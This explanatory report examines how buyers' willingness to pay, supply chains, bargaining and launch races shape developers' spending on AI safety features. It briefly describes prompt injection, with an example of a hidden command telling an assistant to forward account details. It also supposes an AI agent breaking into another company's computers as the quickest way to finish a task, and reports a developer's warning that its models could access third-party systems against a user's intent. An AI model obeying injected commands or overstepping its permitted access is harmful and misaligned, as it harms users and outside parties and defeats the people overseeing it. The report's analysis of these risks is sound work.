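# How purchasing decisions by enterprise and cloud buyers affect investment in AI safety features

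## What are buyers paying for when they buy a safer AI system?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) pay for access to a general-purpose model instead of building their own. Such a model can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in many fields. The companies that train these models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are *developers*. An *enterprise buyer* is an organisation that pays for a model, or for a product with a model inside it, to use in its own work or in something it sells. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model reads or writes.

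A *safety feature* is any property, control or service that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, and watch for misuse once the models are on sale. They have several reasons to pay for such features, some of them unrelated to customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation, with a duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Buyers add a commercial reason, because they will pay extra for some safety features. They tolerate others and refuse a few, depending largely on who suffers when the feature is missing.

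### One purchase, from developer to customer

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions and carries out simple requests, as some real banks do. In early 2026, NatWest Group was about to open an assistant running on OpenAI models to 25,000 customers. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) described a planned assistant that would work out the steps of a customer's payment and then carry them out.

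The bank could buy straight from a developer, but often other firms stand in between. The developer trains the model. A *cloud platform*, meaning a computing provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, hosts the model and sells access to it. A software vendor buys that access, connects the model to the bank's records, sets limits on what it may do and sells the result as a product. The bank then puts the product in front of its customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, end their account of the chain with a "recipient", who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. In this example the software vendor and the bank are both enterprise buyers. The vendor is also a *cloud buyer*, a customer that gets its models through a cloud platform. (The same term covers the platform itself when it licenses a model for resale.)

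One existing arrangement works almost exactly this way. In October 2025, the business software company Salesforce announced that customers in regulated industries could use Anthropic's Claude models in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI assistants (Salesforce, 2025). Agentforce gets the models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models. RBC Wealth Management was an early user, though Anthropic says the tool helps the firm's financial advisers prepare for meetings, so clients did not use the model themselves.

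Money moves the other way, from the bank towards the developer, and the bank's customers typically pay no separate charge for the assistant. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, or $500 per 100,000 credits, which the assistant uses up with each action. The vendor pays for its use of the model out of this income. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud account, the platform bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* put these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The fee was about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and sell rival models.

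So each company has a contract with its neighbours in the supply chain, and the bank may never sign anything with the developer whose model responds to its customers. The bank may also see little of the chain beyond its own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limited view the "accountability horizon", a phrase from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. Faults can still spread beyond direct partners. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a model update, which can reach countless products further down the chain.

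If the bank's assistant tells a customer that closing a savings account early is free when there is a penalty, the customer loses money, and the bank may have to refund it and explain the error to a regulator. If a stranger with a separate account at the same developer uses the same model to write malicious software and attack a hospital, the bank loses nothing and probably never hears of it. But the bank is still paying for the training that might have stopped the stranger, because that training is part of the model.

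### Whose loss it is, and who knows about it

Four terms from economics help to describe the bank's position.

*Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would give up to get a feature. If a shopper would pay up to £10 more for a kettle that switches itself off, their willingness to pay for that feature is £10, even if the shop charges only £4 more. Buyers can also give up things other than money. A bank gives up performance when it accepts slower answers in return for fewer mistakes, and convenience when its staff must approve every transfer.

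*Private harm* is loss from an AI failure that falls on the buyer, much as a broken freezer spoils its owner's food. *External harm* is loss that falls on people outside both the sale and the contract, much as a leaking washing machine ruins the ceiling of the flat below. The freezer's owner has every reason to pay for a better freezer, but the washing machine's owner has less reason to pay for better seals unless the neighbour can make them pay for the damage.

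The bank's customers fall between the two descriptions. They have a contract with the bank but took no part in buying the assistant, so a loss to them starts as external harm. Some of that harm becomes private when the bank loses money through refunds, fines and closed accounts. Customers bear any losses they never notice or never manage to claim.

*Information asymmetry* is a state in which the seller knows more about a product's safety than the buyer can find out. For example, the owner of a house may know that the cellar floods every spring, but a buyer who views it in August can't tell. Reed and colleagues argue that suppliers in an AI supply chain keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. They also point out that sometimes nobody knows about a risk. A supplier may be unaware that it has created one, and some risks appear only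 once technologies from several suppliers interact in live use. Disclosure can cure an information asymmetry, but risks unknown to both buyer and seller call for testing the finished product. The buyer can also know more than the seller, since the bank understands how it will use the assistant far better than the developer does.

### Which features protect whom

Some safety features mainly protect the buyer. The plainest example is reliability, since a bank whose assistant invents a fee or a rule has to correct the mistake. Another is data protection. A corporate buyer may worry that a supplier will keep its data longer than agreed, or use it to train a model that then serves a competitor. A leak brings notification costs, regulatory penalties and possibly a class action, and National Law Review's *The Risk Landscape* (2026) warns that these can far exceed the value of the supplier's contract.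 The strongest data protection available is often *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

Buyers are also paying for resistance to manipulated inputs. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in an email or document, such as an order to forward account details to an outside address. An assistant that opens the document to summarise it may obey the command, so a bank has an interest in a model that resists such attacks.

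Other features mainly protect people outside the sale. The main examples are measures that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on monitoring and on automated classifiers, which sort requests and answers into harmless and dangerous. The company also warned that its checks on customers' identities vary by sales channel. In September 2025 it detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. The target bears the damage from such an attack, regardless of what the attacker paid for the model.

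A bank gets little from such measures in its own use of the assistant, because its staff and customers are not trying to build weapons. It could become the target of an AI-assisted attack, but its own purchase hardly changes the odds of that. It does notice the drawbacks. A classifier sometimes blocks an innocent question, and monitoring may require the developer to keep records of conversations that the bank would rather it deleted. The conflict over records has already mattered commercially for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, lists data retention issues with the model Claude Fable 5 among the company's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

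Features that keep an AI agent within its instructions protect both the buyer and others. The user sets a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, uses other software and may send messages or make payments. If a bank's agent pays the wrong person, the bank and its customer lose money. If an agent breaks into another company's computers because that looked like the quickest way to finish a task, that company is harmed first, and the buyer may then face a claim. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its models could gain access to third-party systems against a user's intent. Protection can come from the model's training, narrow permissions, or a rule that a person must approve any payment above a set sum.

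Who benefits from a safety feature depends on where the agent works. Limits on an agent that can only move money between a customer's own accounts benefit almost no one but the bank and that customer. If the same agent can use the internet freely, strangers have much more at stake. A feature's place in this classification is therefore a judgement about a particular use and can change with that use.

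### Safety, security, privacy and compliance

Sellers rarely divide their products this way. In announcing their partnership, Anthropic and Salesforce offered "trusted AI", data kept "secure", "appropriate safeguards" and "compliance-ready action plans", all within a page or two. Broad terms help sellers because a lawyer, a security chief and a regulator can each find their own concern in them. The categories also overlap in practice. Encrypting customer records, for example, protects them from thieves, keeps them confidential and helps a bank meet its legal duties.

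Specialists also disagree on what "safety" and "security" mean. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines security as the protection of AI systems from threats, and safety as ethical, reliable and fair behaviour in line with human values. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, placing accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security, but acknowledges that misuse is hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists malicious use as one of three main categories of risk, alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, treats misuse as a security issue and defines safety by harm to users and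 organisations. A company could fully meet that definition of safety without considering anyone beyond its own users and customers.

Confusion about what buyers mean by safety matters most when someone tries to measure demand for it. A manager who picks "security" in a survey as the chief concern about AI may be thinking of stolen customer data or a hijacked agent. We can't tell from that answer whether the firm would pay anything to stop a model from helping a stranger attack a hospital.

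From here on, *security* means protecting systems and data against deliberate attack, and *privacy* means controlling who may see, keep and use personal or confidential information. *Compliance* means meeting the demands of a law, regulator or contract and being able to prove it. *Safety*, the broadest term, means protecting anyone from harm from an AI system, whether accidental or deliberate. Security and privacy controls therefore count as safety features, and the useful question about each is whom it protects. Compliance is different because a certificate can satisfy an auditor without making any accident less likely.

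### From a purchase to a safety budget

Buyers' preferences can affect a developer's safety budget in five ways. One is through price. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. Only the agencies' reputations suffer, but the developer can still gain from fixing the fault because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so it can charge them a higher fee. Some of that premium may instead go to a cloud platform if it sells guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs) as a paid extra. Another way is through sales volume. At the same price, a safer model may attract more customers, or existing customers may use it for more sensitive work.

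A developer's managers hear about lost deals quickly, because the sales team can name the customer and the sum it would have spent. Lost deals can also weaken the case for safety if a safety feature drove the customer away. In contract negotiations, a buyer can make a feature a condition of signing, which obliges the developer to provide it regardless of its own priorities. Reputation affects developers more slowly and less predictably. A widely reported failure may deter buyers who weren't affected by it, so reputation is the most likely way for harm to third parties to influence a commercial decision.

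None of this money is earmarked for safety. A higher fee or a saved contract adds to general revenue, and managers then decide whether to spend it on safety work, more computing power or something else. The bank's signal also has to pass through the software vendor and the cloud platform before it reaches the developer, and either of them may respond by changing its own product or switching to another developer's model.

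## How does a buyer's willingness to pay become a developer's safety investment?

Price is the easiest of these routes to express mathematically. Tsoy uses a game in which one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms are enterprise buyers, like the travel agencies with the faulty chatbot. The AI model makes their work cheaper, but they lose reputation or pay fines when it makes mistakes. The developer gains from preventing those mistakes only through the fees it charges the firms.

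### The order of decisions

The game has four stages. First, the developer decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add, perhaps by training the AI model further on the firm's own records. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Every player tries to maximize profit and can foresee how the others will react, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage back to the first. When the developer sets its training budget, it knows how much more it can negotiate in fees if it adds safety, and that the firms will do less safety work if it does more.

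A cost function connects safety work to money:

$$\text{cost per unit of output} = a + \frac{b}{(\text{effective safety data})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is what a unit would cost the firm with a perfectly trained AI model. When the model has only its baseline safety, accidents that more training could have prevented add $b$ to the cost of each unit. The exponent $\beta$ determines how fast that extra cost falls as safety data accumulates. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.

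Effective safety data is $k + n^{\rho}$, where $k$ is the number of training examples the firm collects itself and $n$ is the number the developer supplies, including one that represents the safety the AI model already had. The exponent $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the firm's own work. With $\rho = 0.5$, 100 examples from the developer are worth ten of the firm's own. Giving general data less weight seems fair, since a travel agency's old booking disputes probably teach an AI model more about cancellations than a generic training set does.

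The assumption of diminishing returns has some recent experimental support. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to flag, for example, harmful requests. Error fell towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrank roughly in proportion to $D_0/(D + D_0)$, where $D$ is the number of labels and $D_0$ is the number needed to halve that part. Tsoy's cost function has the same shape when $\beta = 1$. With a simpler kind of probe, error fell more gradually, as it would with a $\beta$ of about 0.6. These results measure detection error, and a firm's accident costs may not follow the same curve.

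Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful. This assumption is more realistic for correcting plain errors than for a classifier that sometimes blocks harmless questions.

### How much safety each side buys

A firm keeps adding safety data until one more example costs as much as it saves. The total at which this happens is

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

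where $\lambda$ is what the firm pays for one example and $A$ is the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by one. The firm treats $k_m$ as a target. If the developer has supplied part of it, the firm adds the rest, and if the developer has supplied more than the target, the firm adds nothing.

The developer's choice depends on the number of firms it serves, $m$, the price it pays for an example, $\lambda_p$, and the share of each firm's gain that reaches it through the fee. Call that share $s$. Tsoy's formulas are then

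$$n_s = \left(\frac{m\, s\, \rho\, \lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)} \qquad n_b = \left(\frac{m\, s\, \rho\, \beta\, b A}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1+\rho\beta)}$$

The developer's best choice is $n_s$ while the firms are still doing their own safety work. Each extra example from the developer then saves the firms from collecting some themselves, so the formula for $n_s$ contains the price of their examples, $\lambda$, but no accident costs. Once the firms stop adding examples, the developer's work reduces accidents directly, and its best choice becomes $n_b$, in which accident costs $bA$ replace $\lambda$. The developer picks the smaller of the two amounts, or does no extra training if that amount is below one.

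The share $s$ is the developer's bargaining power $\phi$, which ranges from 0 to 1, multiplied by a correction for the type of fee. Tsoy writes the correction as $Mq^*/B$, where $M$ is the size of the market, $q^*$ is what a firm would sell to each consumer with a perfectly trained AI model, and $B$ is the profit a firm loses when the fee per unit of output rises by one. The correction equals 1 for subscriptions and is lower for per-token fees.

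All these formulas are approximations that hold when the firms are alike and AI changes their costs too little for one firm to drive the others out of business.

### Twenty travel agencies

Suppose twenty travel agencies subscribe to one developer's AI model. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and let an example cost 1 whoever collects it. Let $\phi = 0.5$, so that each agency and the developer split the gains from their deal equally. Let $bA = 10{,}000$, which is roughly the profit each agency would lose to preventable accidents if nobody did safety work beyond the baseline.

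Each agency's target is 100 examples, the square root of 10,000. With 100 examples, preventable accidents still cost it 10,000/100, or 100. One more example would cost 1 and save about 0.99, so the agency stops at 100.

The developer's formula gives $n_s = (20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)^2 = 25$, which applies because it is smaller than the other amount, $n_b$, which is about 1,357. Those 25 examples are worth only $\sqrt{25} = 5$ to each agency, and each agency adds 95 of its own to reach 100.

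The twenty agencies and the developer would make more combined profit if the developer did more. To find the best amount for the industry, Tsoy removes the bargaining share from the formula, which gives $(20 \times 0.5)^2 = 100$. These 100 examples are worth 10 to each agency, and each agency then adds 90.

| | Developer's examples | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total per agency | Cost to the whole industry |
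|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer chooses | 25 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 1,924 |
| What maximises industry profit | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1,899 |

Safety is the same in both rows, but the industry pays 25 more for it in the first. Training on 100 examples instead of 25 would cost the developer another 75 and save the agencies 5 each, or 100 in total. But after bargaining, the developer would get only half of that saving, 50, in higher fees. That is less than the 75 it would spend, so it doesn't do the extra training.

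Weak bargaining power therefore changes who provides safety in this example, but not how safe the chatbots are. If $\phi$ falls to 0.25, the developer supplies about 6 examples and each agency adds 97.5. If it rises to 0.9, the developer supplies 81 and each agency adds 91. Each chatbot's total safety stays at 100 in both cases.

The example also shows that a buyer may be willing to pay little for the developer's safety work, even when accidents are expensive. An agency would pay at most 5 for the developer's extra 75 examples, because it could get the same protection by collecting five more examples itself.

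### Why the developer isn't paid for all the value it creates

Part of the explanation is that the developer has already paid for training when it negotiates, while an agency can still threaten to do without AI. Economists call a similar difficulty the hold-up problem. In the version that Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes, someone makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular business relationship, and the other side can then use bargaining to capture part of its value unless the contract settled the matter beforehand.

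The rest of the explanation is that the agencies negotiate one at a time. Tsoy models this with a standard method called Nash-in-Nash bargaining. *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) defines it as each pair splitting its own gains on the assumption that every other pair reaches agreement. So each agency pays for what the AI model is worth to that agency, not for the benefit the other nineteen get from the same training.

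This creates a collective-action problem. Together, the agencies would pay the developer 75 for work that saves them 100, but an agency acting alone would be paying mostly for its rivals' savings. A contract that all twenty signed before training began could solve this, though competing firms rarely buy that way.

### When the firms add nothing

The total stays fixed only while the agencies are adding to it. Suppose preventable accidents cost much less, so that $bA$ is 16 instead of 10,000 and each agency's target drops to 4. The developer now chooses $n_b$, about 18.6 examples, which is worth 4.3 to each agency. That exceeds the target, so the agencies do no safety work.

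The developer's decision now sets the level of safety for everyone, and its bargaining power affects accidents. If $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer supplies about 25 examples and total safety goes up from 4.3 to 5.0. If $\phi$ falls to 0.25, the developer supplies so little that the agencies start adding their own data again, which keeps the total from falling below 4.

Firms are more likely to leave all the training to the developer when their own data is expensive, or when the developer has many customers, because one round of training serves them all. A small company that buys a finished AI product probably does this, since it may have neither the data nor the staff to retrain a model. A developer that captures little of the value of safety will supply less of it to such buyers.

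### Fees, numbers and rivalry

The twenty agencies' own spending on safety can also exceed the level that would maximize their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Each agency counts those customers as a gain when it decides how much to spend, although they have only moved from one firm to another within the industry.

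Tsoy uses $\gamma$ to measure how closely products compete, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With twenty firms and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formulas imply that the industry keeps only about 14% of what an individual agency gains by cutting its costs. If the agencies could agree on their own spending as well as the developer's, they would aim for a total of about 37 each instead of 100. The developer would still supply its 100 examples, worth 10, and each agency would add only 27.

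Tsoy's second benchmark, market welfare, adds what consumers gain from their purchases to the industry's profits. By that measure the best total is about 92, so the agencies' total of 100 is only slightly too high. Neither benchmark counts external harm, and if it were included, what looks like overspending could turn out to be underinvestment.

Fiercer competition does not always increase safety. As products become more alike, prices and profits fall, so each firm has less to protect. With twenty firms, the target $k_m$ falls until $\gamma$ reaches about 0.95, then rises. With two firms, the turning point is about 0.67. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) finds a similar effect on quality in general. In its game, two firms pay a provider to adapt its AI model to their work, and lower prices in the firms' own market can leave them with too little reason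 to pay for the adaptation. Consumers in that game always benefit from policies that strengthen competition over quality, but not always from policies that strengthen competition over price.

When more firms are buying, the developer has reason to train more, while the firms have reason to do less safety work themselves. In the first example, going from twenty agencies to forty would raise the developer's choice from 25 to 100 if $bA$ stayed the same. But $bA$ would fall, because more firms would be sharing one market and each would have less profit at risk. An extra firm therefore lowers total safety when there are few firms, but raises it when there are many, because the developer then does all the safety work.

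How the developer charges also affects how much it invests in safety. A subscription adds nothing to an agency's cost of serving one more traveller except the computing used. A charge per token that includes the developer's profit raises that cost further, so the agency sells less and loses business to its rivals. With twenty agencies and $\gamma = 0.5$, every 1 the developer earns this way costs an agency about 1.28 in profit. This leaves less profit for them to share, and the developer's choice falls from 25 examples to about 15. The agencies make up the difference, but they couldn't do so in the case where they add nothing. Tsoy's result is slightly discouraging about the real market, where charging by the token is common.

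### The Gordon-Loeb model

Tsoy's cost function has the same mathematical form as one from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and let $L$ be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then $vL$. If the firm spends $z$, the chance of a breach falls to $S(z, v)$, and the firm's net benefit is

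$$[v - S(z, v)]\,L - z$$

The firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound. One of the two families of breach function that Gordon and Loeb study is

$$S(z, v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how productive the spending is. An agency whose developer did no extra safety training would face this very problem, with an expected loss of 10,000 and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1. It would spend 99, or about 1% of the expected loss.

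Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of breach-probability functions they study, the best security budget never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Often it is much lower. When $\beta = 1$, the maximum is 25%. A firm reaches that maximum, with a best budget of 100,000 dollars, if, for example, $\alpha = 0.00001$, a breach is certain without extra spending and the loss $L$ is 400,000 dollars. If only half of attacks would succeed without extra spending, the best budget drops to about 41,000 dollars, or 21% of the expected loss, which is now 200,000 dollars.

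The 37% limit depends on the shape of the breach function. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved it for every function that never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk removed by each extra pound never increases. Tsoy's cost function meets these conditions for any positive $\beta$, whereas Gordon and Loeb required $\beta$ to be at least 1.

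In Lelarge's proof, $x$ is the best budget and $R$ is the expected loss that remains after spending it. The last pound removes one pound of expected loss, which is a fraction $1/R$ of what remains. Every earlier pound removed at least as large a fraction, so the loss before any spending was at least $R e^{x/R}$. The budget is therefore at most $(x/R)e^{-x/R}$ of that original loss, which never exceeds $1/e$.

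The limit fails when later spending is unusually effective. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) considers threats that a large enough budget can remove almost entirely. As the firm nears that budget, each pound removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. Willemson shows that the best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own general assumptions, and nearly 100% if one technical condition is relaxed.

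Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about average losses) and that it already has basic security in place, so new spending brings no fixed costs. A more cautious firm would spend more. Fixed costs can raise total spending above the limit or make protection not worth buying.

The bound limits what a firm should spend, which is different from its willingness to pay. The agency that spends 99 reduces its expected loss from 10,000 to 100. If it had no cheaper way to get that protection, the agency would be willing to pay up to 9,900, or 99% of the expected loss. A developer can therefore earn little from safety that a buyer values highly if the buyer has a cheap alternative.

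In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, a serious risk doesn't guarantee demand either. Very vulnerable information is so hard to protect that a modest budget achieves almost nothing. With the same values of $\alpha$ and $L$, a firm should spend nothing when the chance of a successful attack is above about 70% or below about 10%. The decision depends on how much the spending reduces the loss, so a company that is very worried about prompt injection might still refuse to pay for a defence that stops only a few attacks.

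### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes only low-impact errors. The cost function requires accidents that happen often enough to have a dependable average cost and that become steadily rarer as training data grows. A chatbot's mistakes about cancellation fees fit that description, but a model helping someone build a weapon does not, because one success could do enormous damage and there may be no earlier cases to estimate the odds from. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because no firm facing one would care only about averages.

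The main welfare measure also counts the traveller's benefit from a booking but omits the harm from accidents, which is the money lost to bad advice. In an appendix, Tsoy subtracts any of this loss that fines don't already cover and finds that the best level of safety spending can rise or fall. More safety makes each booking less risky, but it also lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more bookings, each with some risk that training can't remove. If training can prevent most of the harm, counting it raises the best level of spending.

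The main game has only one developer, and this lack of competition is its largest gap for a study of buyers. Another appendix sketches a market with several developers, in which a firm can threaten to switch to a different AI model. Tsoy concludes that this threat lowers fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. The conclusion depends on switching being costly, since otherwise developers would undercut one another until none made any money from customers. It also depends on developers and firms pairing up before anyone decides how much to spend on safety. A developer in this version therefore can't win or lose a customer over how safe its model is, so the game leaves out the lost deals that a real sales team would report to its managers.

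## Why can a market with willing buyers still supply too little safety?

The travel agencies in Tsoy's game want safer chatbots and can pay for them. But the developer trains its AI model less than would maximise industry profit, because it collects only part of what the training is worth. The game also assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, that the agencies know how good the model is, and that no rival developer is hurrying to launch first. When these assumptions fail, a market with willing buyers can supply even less safety.

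### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose a company buys an AI agent and spends $s$ on making it safe. The chance of a serious accident is then $1/(1+s)$, so an accident is certain if the company spends nothing and has a 50% chance if it spends 1. The accident would do 100 units of harm. Counting the safety spending itself, the expected cost to everyone is

$$s + \frac{100}{1+s}$$

This is lowest when the last unit of spending prevents one unit of expected harm, which happens when $(1+s)^2 = 100$. The best $s$ is therefore 9. At that level, the chance of an accident is 10% and the expected cost is 19.

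Now suppose that only 25 of the 100 units are private harm. The company counts only those 25 and spends 4 on safety, which leaves a 20% chance of an accident. Spending 9 instead would cost it 5 more and save it only 2.5. It would also save people outside the sale 7.5, but they have no part in the decision. The company therefore spends 5 less than would be best for everyone affected, taken together. If it bore 1 unit of harm or less, it would spend nothing.

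In the formula, the company can buy any amount of safety, but many real features are all-or-nothing. If the company could spend only 4 or 9, it would spend 9 once its own share of the harm passed 50, even though others would still bear almost half. Harm to others therefore doesn't cause underinvestment when the buyer's own stake is large enough to justify the feature.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper written at OpenAI by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, gives examples of harms that buyers share and harms that fall on others. It describes a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both drivers and pedestrians, so a driver who pays for good ones protects both. Courts use software to assess the risk posed by people awaiting trial, but a biased score harms the accused, and whoever bought the software may never notice.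 Misuse of an AI model is more like the court software, since a bank loses nothing when another customer of the same developer attacks a hospital.

It is hard to hold any one company responsible for some harms. Askell and colleagues mention falling trust in online information and losses to future generations, who can't penalise anyone today. Very large harms are a problem too, because a company can lose no more than it owns. In the example, a firm with assets of 25 would spend 4 even if a court held it responsible for all 100. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI.

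### Buyers who can't tell safe from unsafe

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. To apply his argument to AI, suppose half of developers sell safe systems, which are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 90 to supply. The other half sell unsafe systems, which are worth 70 and cost 60. Buyers who could tell them apart would buy both kinds at different prices, and every sale would create a gain of 10.

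Buyers who can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones will pay at most the average value, 85. A developer of safe systems would lose 5 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers realize that only unsafe systems remain and pay no more than 70, though each would have paid 95 for a system it knew to be safe.

Buyers and sellers together lose 10 for each safe system that goes unsold. If the developers who left switched to making unsafe systems, buyers and sellers would lose nothing overall, because safety adds 30 to both a system's value and its cost in this example. The only people worse off would be those outside the sale whom the safe systems would have protected.

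Once safe systems make up two-thirds of the market, the average value reaches 90 and their developers can afford to stay. But a developer, unlike the owner of a used car, decides how good its product will be. As long as buyers pay the same for safe and unsafe systems, a developer can save 30 on each sale by leaving out the safety work, so even a large majority of safe systems may not last.

Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know more than buyers, which is only sometimes true of AI. An enterprise buyer can measure how often an assistant misstates a fee. It will have more trouble judging failures that happen once in a million conversations, or checking whether the developer deletes its records. Sometimes the developer doesn't know how safe its product is either. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks, the kind of software inside these AI models, are hard to interpret even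 for specialists. An overconfident developer may therefore underinvest in safety without deceiving anyone. Buyers can also learn more before they pay, such as through independent tests.

### One product for careful and careless buyers

Well-informed buyers may still get too little safety from a seller with market power. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that such a seller chooses quality to suit its marginal buyer, the one who would leave first if the price rose, because that buyer limits what the seller can charge. But the total benefit of higher quality depends on what the average buyer would pay for it, so the seller may supply too little safety if the marginal buyer values it less than the average buyer does.

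Suppose a developer sells one AI model at one price to 100 businesses. Eighty use it for sensitive work, value it at 110 each and would pay 12 more for a safety feature. The other 20 use it to draft advertisements, value it at 100 and would pay only 2 more. The feature costs 5 per customer, and the developer has no other costs.

| What the developer sells | Price | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
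| No safety feature | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Safety feature, at a price that keeps everyone | 102 | 100 | 9,700 |
| Safety feature, at a price only the careful will pay | 122 | 80 | 9,360 |

The developer leaves the feature out, even though it is worth 1,000 to the customers as a group and would cost only 500.

The developer could avoid this result by selling the feature separately. At a price of 12, the 80 careful businesses would buy it and the developer would earn an extra 560. Developers can sell zero data retention this way because they can switch it on for individual customers, but they would struggle to do the same with training built into the AI model everyone uses.

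The effect Spence described can also lead a developer to supply too much safety. If the customers closest to leaving are hospitals that will use AI only with strong safeguards, the developer will provide more safety than its average customer wants. It is hard to say in general which kind of customer is closest to leaving in today's market, and it probably differs between products.

Competition would help the 80 careful businesses, since a rival could attract them by offering the feature. But rivals also compete to be first, which can make safety worse.

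### The race to launch

A developer that delays a launch to do more testing gives up revenue, so choosing when to launch also means choosing how much to spend on safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice as a game between two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI product that may be unsafe. If a firm launches immediately, everyone in the market finds out whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it after an accident. Alternatively, the firm can test the product privately in the first period and then decide whether to launch in the second.

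To put numbers on the game, suppose a safe product earns 100 per period if it has the whole market. An unsafe one costs its seller 100 in liability. Two firms that launch together split the profit or liability equally. Let the chance that a product is unsafe be 55%, so that an immediate launch loses 10 on average in the first period (45 minus 55). Let testing be perfect, so that waiting avoids the loss. The two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5. Finally, a firm that launches a safe product first keeps 90% of the market when its rival arrives later. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

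| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| **Firm launches now** | 31.7 | 23.7 |

Each firm earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn 23.7 each. If both had waited, they would have earned 28.7 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, using the two firms' joint profit as the benchmark. If an accident does more harm than the firms pay for, other people lose as well.

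Whether the firms race depends on the *first-mover advantage*, the extra market share that goes to whoever launches first. If the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, both firms wait. At 70%, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do, so the fear that the other will launch first can be enough to start a race.

Correlated risks make a race more likely. Suppose the first firm keeps 80%. If the products' risks are independent, both firms may still wait, but if the products are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, launching now is always the better choice. The head start matters only when both products turn out to be safe, which happens more often when they share strengths and flaws. Choi and colleagues expect such correlation in AI because most developers use similar methods.

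Buyers contribute to the first-mover advantage. Once a company has built an AI model into its daily work, switching is expensive, and its use of the model produces data that helps the developer improve it. An enterprise buyer that signs early and finds it hard to leave therefore makes racing more attractive to developers, even if the buyer cares about safety. But the advantage may be weaker than the game assumes. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market and regulation, and that some studies find these benefits often outweigh those of going first.

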